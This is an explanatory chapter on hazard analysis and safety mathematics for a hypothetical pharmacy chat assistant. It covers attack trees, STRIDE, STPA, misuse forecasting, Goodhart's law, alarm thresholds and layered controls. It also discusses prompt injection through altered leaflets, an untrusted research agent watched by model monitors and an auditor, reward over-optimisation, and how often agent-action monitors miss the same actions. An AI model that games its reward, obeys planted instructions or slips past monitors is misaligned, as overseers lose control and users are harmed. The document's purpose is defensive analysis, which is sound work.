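An attack tree helps a team compare different ways of carrying out the same misuse. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it on branches below. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough. Others are steps that the attacker must all complete. The team estimates what each of the lowest actions would cost the attacker, then works upwards:

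- cost of a goal with alternatives = min(c₁, …, cₙ)
- cost of a goal with several necessary steps = c₁ + … + cₙ

Schneier's main example is a safe. For an attacker without special equipment, the cheapest way in is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. The safe's owner could pay that person more, which might raise the necessary bribe to $80,000. But the attacker could then switch to threats, which would cost $60,000. The benefit of blocking one route depends on how much the next cheapest one costs.

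The pharmacy could draw an attack tree for a fraudster who wants refunds on parcels he has received. He might lie to the assistant, bribe an employee, or take over another customer's account to redirect the refund to his own card. The account takeover would fail because the order system refunds only the original card. Lying costs almost nothing, while a bribe would probably cost more than a £50 refund.

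Suppose the pharmacy blocks refunds to an account after two disputed claims, and a new account with a different card and address costs the fraudster £120. With refunds limited to £50, each account can earn him at most £100, so he loses money. If the pharmacy later raised the limit to £80, each account could earn him £160. This small change to the permitted actions would make the fraud profitable again, even though the two-claim rule stayed the same.

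How much an attack's cost matters depends on the attacker. As Schneier points out, organised criminals may accept expensive attacks and the risk of jail, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery. The sums above would also be of little use in predicting what a former employee would do if they wanted revenge and didn't care about profit.

A team that forgets an alternative may overestimate the cost of an attack, because the attacker can choose the route the team missed. If the team forgets a necessary step, it may underestimate the cost. Schneier suggests giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Teams also need to revise the costs as attacks become easier.

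### STRIDE

Microsoft's STRIDE gives a team a checklist to supplement its imagination. The team draws a diagram of how data moves between people, programs and databases, and marks the points where it passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. It then considers six kinds of threat, whose initials form the name:

- **Spoofing:** someone logs in as another customer.
- **Tampering:** someone alters a medicine leaflet in the database.
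- **Repudiation:** a customer denies having requested a refund, and the logs can't settle the dispute.
- **Information disclosure:** the assistant reveals another person's order.
- **Denial of service:** someone fills the pharmacist's queue with fake questions.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a customer gets the assistant to use a power reserved for staff.

Java Code Geeks, a site for software developers, describes these as generalised threats, which a team can reuse across projects. The list is good at prompting people to consider dull problems such as incomplete logs. But all six categories concern security, so the pharmacy could complete the checklist and still miss what may be its most serious hazard, a customer who asks an honest question and believes a wrong answer.

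### STPA and accidents in which nothing fails

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts and considers how each might fail. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) because accidents can also happen when every part does what its designers specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company that fitted an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the devices detected the ferries' movement and disabled the cars as designed, so nobody could drive them off.

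The Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. The software was supposed to do this when sensors on the legs detected the landing, but extending the legs also produced false signals. This behaviour was expected, but the engineers had not included it in the software requirements. Thomas (2024) teaches STPA using the same kind of accident, in which the controller issues an unsafe command because its internal picture of the situation is wrong.

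The analysis has four steps. In the first, the team decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as injury to a customer, and which hazards could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under some worst-case conditions. For the pharmacy, one hazard is that a customer has wrong information about whether two medicines are safe together. The model inventing a fact is only one possible cause, and if the team treated it as the hazard, it might overlook other causes, such as an out-of-date leaflet.

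The team then draws who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives. The assistant controls the conversation, the pharmacist can take it over, and her manager controls how many other jobs she has. The third step is to consider how each control action could be unsafe. Handing a conversation to the pharmacist could go wrong in four ways:

- The assistant doesn't hand over, and the customer acts on a wrong answer.
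- It hands over when it shouldn't, such as by putting someone with a suspected overdose in a queue when they need an ambulance.
- It hands over too late, after the customer has taken the tablets.
- It ends the handover too soon and starts answering again before the pharmacist has finished.

In the final step, the team works out why each of these might happen. Suppose the chat software closes any conversation after five minutes without a message. A customer asks about two medicines, and the assistant correctly hands her over to the pharmacist, who spends six minutes checking. The chat closes before the pharmacist replies, and the last message on the screen is the assistant's earlier remark that the remedy is "generally well tolerated". The customer may then take the remedy, even though every part of the system met its specification.

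Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and others, at a lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so this is not independent evidence, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. This is encouraging, but that estimate was made with hindsight, and the pilot did not test AI safety.

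### Foreseeable misuse of driving systems

A driver-assistance camera can work properly and still fail to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by the limits of a function's specification or performance. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults.

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, both direct and indirect. Direct misuse can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a street full of pedestrians. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control or its consequences worse. For example, a driver who has stopped watching the road can't correct a steering error by the system. The distinction helps carmakers choose controls. The car could use map data to prevent the driver from switching the system on outside motorways,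 and an eye-tracking camera to detect when he stops paying attention.

Under the standard, engineers look for hazardous scenarios and try to reduce both the known and the unknown ones. To do this, they need a description of where and how the system should operate. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, so a carmaker needs other methods to deal with a driver who disables the camera on purpose.

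### Applying the methods to the pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy could combine the results in one table. The entries here are hypothetical, and a real team would need pharmacists and fraud staff to correct them.

| Unwanted use | Who does it | Path to harm | Control | Where the control sits | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a wrong answer | An over-trusting patient | She asks whether a cold remedy is safe with her tablets, believes a wrong "yes" and takes both | Check the medicines against a table of known interactions before replying, and send any match to the pharmacist | Software between the model and the customer | In a trial with realistic questions, the share of people who would take an unsafe combination stays below a limit set in advance |
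| Asking for a child's dose | A tired parent | The assistant calculates a dose from an adult leaflet, and the child takes too much | Hand over any question about a dose for a particular person | The model's instructions and a separate filter | Pharmacists write several hundred such questions, many of them indirect, and count how often the assistant replies with a dose |
| Claiming refunds for parcels that arrived | A refund fraudster | He lies repeatedly and keeps each claim under £50 | Stop refunds by chat after two disputed claims linked to the same account, card or address | Order system | Test accounts can't get a third refund whatever they type, and few honest customers lose access |
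| Hiding a hostile instruction in a document | Someone who can alter a leaflet before the pharmacy imports it | The assistant treats the hidden text as a command and leaves out a warning or changes an order | Reject leaflets that differ from the approved version, and allow changes to orders only after the customer confirms them on a separate screen | Leaflet database and order system | The import check rejects altered test leaflets, and harmless test instructions placed beyond that check never change an order |
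| Reading someone else's orders | A former partner who knows the password | He learns about a pregnancy or an illness | Send a code to the customer's phone before showing past orders | Login system | Testers who have only the password can't see any orders |
| Filling the pharmacist's queue | A prankster | A customer with an urgent question waits behind hundreds of fake ones | Limit open handovers per account, and let the pharmacist sort them by urgency | Handover queue | During a simulated flood, a genuine urgent question reaches her within two minutes |
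| Using the chat in an emergency | A frightened relative | He describes an overdose and waits for a reply before calling an ambulance | Show the emergency number immediately | Chat software, with a filter that reacts to slight signs of danger | Testers describe emergencies in many different ways, and the team investigates every miss |

Most of these controls are outside the language model, so the pharmacy can apply them even though it rents the model. The evidence for each control has to concern that control and the harm it is meant to address. A high accuracy score would be poor evidence about the over-trusting patient, because it doesn't measure what people do when an answer is wrong.

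The rows also affect one another. If the assistant hands over every question about doses, it fills the queue that the pharmacy is trying to keep clear. A team that assigned each row to a different person could easily miss this, but an STPA diagram would show all the handovers going to one pharmacist.

### Starting from a model's capabilities

A company that trains a general-purpose model has no complete list of intended uses to turn into misuse cases. In the January 2025 draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore starts with what the model will probably be able to do. The procedure concerns deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, and much of it takes place before training:

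1. **Forecast the model's capabilities.** The developer studies comparable models, preferably ones that many people already use and researchers have examined closely. It considers how people have misused them and how well their safeguards have worked. If a weaker model already poses a risk, the developer should give priority to measuring that risk in the new one.
2. **Write threat profiles.** One capability may need several profiles. A criminal gang and a foreign government might both want to automate the search for software flaws, but they would use the results differently.
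3. **Estimate likelihood and impact.** The developer considers how many people might want to cause the harm, what they could afford, and what already stands in their way, such as controls on physical materials.
4. **Subtract what is possible without the model.** The comparison includes existing AI models and other digital tools, so the result is the marginal risk.
5. **Map each risk to controls.** The developer explains why the planned controls would be adequate and decides what it will do if later tests show that they aren't.

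The Institute allows both numerical and qualitative estimates. Suppose criminals who send fake pharmacy emails defraud 1,000 people a year of £400 each, and a developer expects its new model to raise the number of victims to 1,150. The total harm would be £460,000, but the marginal harm would be 150 × £400, or £60,000. If a rival's model would already have raised the number to 1,100, the new model's marginal harm falls to £20,000.

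Comparing a model's harm with a baseline helps a developer avoid spending heavily on a risk that the model barely changes, but it can hide a gradual increase in total harm. If five developers release models one after another and each model adds 50 victims, each developer can report a marginal harm of £20,000 a year, although together they have added £100,000 a year. Developers should report the total harm and the date of the baseline as well as the marginal harm.

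The forecasts may also be wrong, particularly when a new model differs greatly from earlier ones. If a forecast is uncertain, the Institute recommends measuring more often during development and possibly giving experts access to unfinished versions. It also suggests comparing past forecasts with what happened after similar models came out. Unlike STPA, the procedure covers only deliberate misuse, so it would not identify the problem of the pharmacy's chat closing too soon.

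### Khlaaf's criticism of borrowed safety terms

Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed terms and techniques from safety and security engineering without the system-level analysis that makes them meaningful. One such technique is failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail. It suits hardware because engineers can measure how often a type of valve or switch breaks. Software doesn't wear out, but a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur, so component failure rates are little help in finding the cause. Machine-learning models are even harder to analyze this way because their designers choose the learning method but don't determine what the model learns.

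Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about the term "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers often use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and updating the model later, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to stress testing. This probing can still be useful, but a company that says it has "red-teamed" a model may give the public more confidence than the work justifies.

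She suggests instead stating the operating conditions first and looking for hazards within them. She proposes five categories: the area of application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem enters, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the categories and consider how they interact. For instance, a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers in darker-skinned patients. The assessors then rate each hazard by severity and probability, add controls, and rate it again.

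The category for people includes the jobs a human overseer might do, such as correcting errors, taking responsibility for decisions, or simply being a "warm body". Khlaaf argues that putting a person in the process is a control only once somebody has decided what that person is there to do.

The weak part of the proposal is the rating, which depends on the probability of each hazard. Khlaaf leaves estimating those probabilities to future research, and until somebody works out how to do it, her ratings could be as subjective as the security scores she criticises. The search for hazards is still worthwhile without the ratings.

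General-purpose models present a more basic difficulty because they have so many possible uses. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 323 pairs before an assessor considers users, assets or other factors. The pharmacy works mainly in one area, so it has about 19 pairs to consider. The developer of its underlying model may have to consider all 323, and "human health" alone could mean a pharmacy, a hospital or a dieting app.

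Khlaaf argues that developers should assess specific uses rather than every conceivable use at once. Aviation regulators, similarly, certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. But this approach helps only companies willing to rule out some uses, and those offering public chatbots rule out almost none.

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining properties such as stability and robustness for AI systems in general, then refining them for each type of system and application. This could give engineers a common vocabulary, but someone would still have to work out what robustness means for a particular use, such as answering questions about blood-pressure tablets.

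A model developer could at least state the conditions in which it has tested the model, such as conversations in English where the model cannot spend money. Even without a list of the model's uses, the pharmacy would then know that the developer had not tested how the model handles refunds.

### Attempts to apply STPA to frontier AI

Mylius reports that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mention workshops, discussions with experts and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Several researchers had already argued for using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on AI. In earlier work he cites, Rismani and colleagues (2024) applied it to narrow systems, and Ayvali (2025) to the wider process of developing AI.

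Mylius tries STPA on a published scenario in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research. The agent can read and write confidential code and use the web, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Other models and a human auditor monitor it. Mylius lists six possible losses and focuses on the theft of intellectual property. He then examines how the actions meant to prevent it could go wrong, such as a team shutting the agent down too late or an auditor approving harmful work.

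He concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. The demonstration makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because he did not have another team analyse the same scenario with a different method. He also started with an existing list of 18 hazards, so the exercise tested how well STPA explains known hazards more than how well it finds new ones.

That list departs from the advice of Leveson and Thomas, who recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component. Mylius defines the system as the whole company, which makes the AI agent a component, yet all four hazards he shows begin with the agent. His analysis was a deliberately limited demonstration, but a company that copied it could miss simpler problems. A hazard such as "confidential code leaves the company" would also cover an employee who pastes the code into a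 public website.

The attempt suggests that a practical way to analyse general-purpose models is to take one deployment at a time. Mylius could draw the controllers and feedback because he had chosen a single deployment with known users, tools and surroundings. A frontier developer can do the same for its internal uses and for the products it runs. For a model that it rents to thousands of other companies, it could analyse the parts it controls, such as access, monitoring and the decision to withdraw the model, but each customer would have to complete the diagram. Mylius suggests that language models could take on more of this work from experts. The experts would still have to check for hazards that both they and the model had overlooked.

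## The mathematics of training objectives, thresholds and metrics

The pharmacy needs some fairly simple mathematics, as well as a list of hazards, to decide how cautious to make its assistant and how many tests to run. Most of the formulas need numbers that can only come from the use case, such as how much worse a missed warning is than a needless one.

### How a proxy and a goal come apart

Training improves whatever the developer measures. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier lets it tune the assistant on customer ratings, while pharmacists separately check a sample of the answers. The figures are hypothetical:

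| Stage | Average rating out of 100 | Answers pharmacists judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70 | 80% |
| After some tuning | 80 | 86% |
| After much more tuning | 92 | 78% |

At first both figures rise, because customers prefer correct answers. Later the assistant earns better ratings by sounding more certain, and its answers get worse.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this pattern as a sign of over-optimisation. The proxy score, Ĵ, rises from one stage of training to the next while the performance that independent assessors find, J, falls. The paper also defines a proxy gap, g = Ĵ − J, but only for scores on a common scale. A rating out of 100 and a percentage of correct answers do not really share a scale, so the pharmacy should report both figures instead of subtracting them.

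*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reproduced the rise and fall in a synthetic experiment. A fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges, and a second model, the proxy, learned to predict its preferences. As training against the proxy moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then declined. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the rise as following the square root of the distance moved, so even before the decline, quadrupling the distance only about doubled the gain.

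Over-optimisation can happen without training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it across several training methods and also when a system generates many answers and picks the one with the best score. The pharmacy could therefore encounter it without changing the rented model.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often group under his name.

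In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. The size of the effect is easy to work out if the goal and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve:

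expected goal = score × V_goal / (V_goal + V_noise)

Here V is the variance, a measure of spread, and the goal and the score are measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal. Picking the highest-scoring answer still helps, but by less than the difference in scores, and a developer who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for this gap.

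Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Storm damage predictions based on those readings would be good in ordinary weather but poor in a hurricane.

In causal Goodhart, changing the proxy does not change the goal, because a third factor caused both. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. Training another model to score well on those predictions then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

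The adversarial form involves other people or systems with aims of their own. In one story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its results might not hold for this form, because the models it tested were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Models have become much more capable since 2022, so developers should be wary of extrapolating from the paper's curves.

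*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a proxy further is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which version applies depends on the tail of the proxy's error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. If huge errors are common enough, most of the top-scoring answers will have badly wrong scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression, in which the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero and then turns negative.

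A developer seldom knows the tail in advance, because huge errors are rare in ordinary data. The practical defence is to keep a second measure out of training, such as the pharmacists' checks, and to stop training when that measure starts to fall. This defence does not help if both measures share a flaw. For example, software might estimate how much care patients need from what their care has cost, and its developer might then test it against the next year's costs.

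### Setting a threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a customer's question involves a dangerous combination of medicines. The assistant can act, by handing over to the pharmacist, or it can carry on. Acting on a harmless question costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive (a false alarm). Carrying on with a dangerous one costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative (a miss). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

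- acting: (1 − p) × C_FP
- carrying on: p × C_FN

The assistant should act when the first is no greater than the second. Rearranging gives the threshold:

act when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the assistant should hand over even when it is 97% sure that the combination is safe. Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that standard methods aim for the highest accuracy and so in effect use a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

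A company that makes a revision app for pharmacy students might use the same model to decide when to interrupt a student with a warning. No patient is involved, and a needless interruption is about as annoying as a missed warning, so the app's threshold would be near 50%. The shop should send a question with a 10% chance of danger to the pharmacist, but the app should let it pass without a warning. A supplier that shipped the model with one fixed threshold would serve at least one of these customers badly.

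Even a single use can need several thresholds. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves an honest one. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Correct decisions also have consequences here, so each C becomes the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one. For a $1,000 payment, C_FP is $40 and C_FN is $1,020, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is about 4% or higher. For a $50 payment, the threshold is about 23%.

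The harms from each kind of error need not be measured in money, but someone has to compare them, and it is hard to say how many minutes of a pharmacist's time equal one poisoning. Any threshold implies a ratio between these harms, even if the team setting it avoids the question. Calculating the ratio from the threshold at least lets others see it and object to it.

The rule also needs real probabilities, which many models do not supply. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give scores far too close to 0 or 1, so the developer should find the right cut-off by experiment. Scores can also mislead if the training data contained far more misuse than the system will meet in use. When only the base rate (the share of misuse among all requests) has changed, the correction is simple in odds:

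new odds = old odds × (odds of misuse in use / odds of misuse in training)

Suppose half the training examples were misuse and the model assigns a request a 95% probability of misuse, which is odds of 19 to 1. If only 1 request in 10,000 is misuse in service, the corrected odds are 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%.

### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

The same arithmetic applies to a filter that only flags requests. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives a million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is misuse. The filter catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests.

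| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, about 0.9%, are right. People who see "catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%" usually expect a much higher share, because they overlook how many honest requests there are. Psychologists and statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

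Accuracy is a particularly poor metric here because the filter classifies 99.0% of requests correctly, while a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

If a human reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, reviewing all of them takes about 336 hours, or three and a half hours for every real case. There are 9,999 false alarms and 95 real cases, so under the cost rule, reviewing every flag is worthwhile only if a missed case costs more than about 105 times as much as a needless review. At a ratio of fifty to one, the pharmacy should not review them all.

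Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found no experiments on how many false alarms computer-security staff will tolerate. Research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false, and 99% of the alarms in the pharmacy's pile are false.

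Even if the filter caught all 100 cases of misuse, only 1% of its flags would be correct. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01% of honest requests, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half the flags would be correct. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

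*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. The pharmacy could also put a second automatic check between the filter and the reviewer. If that check passed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, the reviewer would see about 585 flags, 15% of them correct, but would miss about ten real cases that the check had removed. These figures assume that the second check isn't fooled by the same honest requests as the first.

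### Training for changed inputs

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a number that says how wrong the model's answers are. A developer who wants robustness can train instead for the worst version of each input that the model might meet:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for an input, y for the right answer and L for the loss. A(x) is the set of allowed changes to x, and E means the average over inputs. The inner part of the formula is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause for a given input. Training adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst-case losses.

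Suppose a customer could write the same question in three ways, with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average loss is 0.4, but the robust objective uses the highest, 0.9. Using the worst case is appropriate if someone hostile chooses the wording. For accidental changes, such as typing errors, an average weighted by how often each one occurs may be better, because a model trained against very rare mistakes could do worse on common ones.

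The formula doesn't specify what belongs in A(x). For the pharmacy, it should include misspelt medicines, missing punctuation and brand names in place of generic ones. It must not include changing "50 mg" to "500 mg", which alters only one character but can change the right answer. For a camera that reads road signs, the set should include rain, glare and mud. Image recognition researchers often use a mathematically convenient set in which every pixel may change by a small amount. A model that withstood every such change could still misread a sign that had been knocked sideways.

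A claim that a model is "robust" means little without the set of allowed changes to its input. If the set is too small, it omits changes that users will make, and if it is too large, it can force the model to treat different questions alike. Developers cannot search every allowed change to a sentence, so they train on the most damaging ones they can find, a method called adversarial training. The worst loss they find is therefore a lower bound on the true worst loss.

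### Trading harm against usefulness, or limiting it

A developer who cares about both usefulness U and harm H can combine them in two ways:

- weighted sum: maximise U − λH
- constrained objective: maximise U, subject to H ≤ h

The weight λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up to avoid a unit of harm. The limit h sets how much harm is acceptable. These can look like two routes to the same result, but some acceptable systems are out of reach of any weight. Suppose the pharmacy can choose among three versions of its assistant and will accept at most one harmful answer in 10,000:

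| Version | Useful answers per 100 questions | Harmful answers per 10,000 questions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Middle | 65 | 1 | 65 − λ |
| Bold | 90 | 4 | 90 − 4λ |

The constrained objective selects the middle version, which is the most useful one within the limit. The weighted sum never selects it, because the bold version scores highest when λ is below 7.5 and the cautious version scores highest when λ is above 7.5. A team that kept adjusting the weight would switch between a version that does too much harm and one that is not useful enough.

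Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for a continuous problem. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but minimising a weighted sum of cos x and sin x always gives 0 or π/2. The weighted sum is reliable when the problem is convex, which roughly means that the trade-off curve has no dents, but neural network training is rarely convex.

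Weights are also awkward to choose. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to run with half its connections removed. Finding a suitable weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method could do it in one. Their illustration of such a method adjusts the weight during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(H − h))

The weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it, at a rate set by η. On the cosine problem, this update worked only with an extra damping term.

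Their best argument is about accountability. Lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, even when it means accepting a few more unsafe answers in exchange for slightly more helpful ones, whereas raising h from 1 to 4 in 10,000 is a visible decision that somebody has to defend.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model may meet the limit on its training data but exceed it on new data. They also concede that a weighted sum may suit softer preferences, such as shorter answers. The limit covers only measured harm, so Goodhart's law also applies to H. If the pharmacy counts only the harmful answers that customers complain about, training could produce a model that meets the limit but still makes harmful mistakes that customers don't notice.

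### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the pharmacy runs n tests and sees no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3:

upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3/n

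Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3% at this level of confidence.

To support a claim of fewer than 1 harmful answer in 10,000, the pharmacy needs 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the pharmacy would need about 47,000 tests in total with no second failure. The target of one unsafe failure in a million operations, which McDermid and colleagues mention for some products, would take three million tests with no failures.

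The tests must also resemble real use and be independent of one another. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 questions are closer to 300 independent tests than to 30,000. A random sample of real traffic avoids that problem, but if 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, a sample of 30,000 would contain only about three cases, too few to estimate the filter's miss rate reliably.

The rule fails when an adversary picks the inputs. Suppose one wording in a billion makes the assistant reveal another customer's order. All 30,000 random tests would almost certainly be clean, and it would be true that random questions rarely cause the failure. But an attacker can search for that wording, and once he finds it, he can use it every time, so that all his requests cause the failure, and pass it on. The pharmacy would have to test against people who are trying to break the system and report how skilled they were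 and how long they had. Even then, it could not turn a clean result into a failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

### When the miss rates of layered controls multiply

Developers often combine several controls because each one is imperfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the fraction of attacks that gets past all of them as m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, where mᵢ is the fraction that control i misses, assuming the controls fail independently. Two such filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

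Independence makes an enormous difference. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, the answer is still 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. For two controls, the formula that always holds is:

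P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor usually goes unmeasured, but Yang (2026) measured it for controls on AI agents in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The test used 560 proposed actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a database. One control was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

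| Pair of controls | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A control's score in isolation is a poor guide to what it adds to other controls. When the first language model missed an action, the second also missed it about half the time. The text patterns were slightly worse alone but caught much more of what the first model had missed. Yang also found that extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count, but caught nothing that the stacks of three language models had missed.

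These results come from fixed examples with no attacker adapting to the controls, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that none of them matched. The pattern set also had an advantage because its developers had used many of the examples to improve it. On a collection they had not used, it missed 52.9%. Several of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action to a human counted as catching it. The pharmacy also has to decide whether its handovers count as catches.

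Engineers had seen shared failures in ordinary software long before. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without consulting one another. Each version passed more than 99% of a million tests run in 1984. Two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, whereas independent failures at the versions' individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Some students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs.

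A second model bought from another company may still make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it fails more often.

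The pharmacy can best estimate a joint miss rate by running all the controls on the same test cases and counting the cases that every control misses. It can also look for shared causes of those misses. Suppose 2% of dangerous questions involve a medicine so new that neither the language model nor the table of interactions covers it. If both controls treat an unknown medicine as safe, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 2%, however well they handle other questions. Handing over every question about a medicine that is missing from the table would remove that cause.

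## Experiments on how well people find misuse and oversee AI

The quality of a hazard list depends on how well its writers can find possible misuse, and handing an AI's answer to a pharmacist helps only if she notices when it is wrong. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in small studies and often with students.

### Attack trees and misuse cases compared

Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared their own method, misuse cases, with Schneier's attack trees in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*. According to the summary by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, attack trees seemed to help the 63 student participants identify more threats, but the students did not prefer either method.

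Opdahl and Sindre's experiment did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so the higher count alone does not show better analysis. A team that lists forty threats to the pharmacy's assistant, half of them impossible, has not necessarily done better than a team that lists twenty-five real ones. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) describes this experiment and another as finding that attack trees allowed better analysis, but for this experiment it would be safer to say that participants listed more threats with attack trees.

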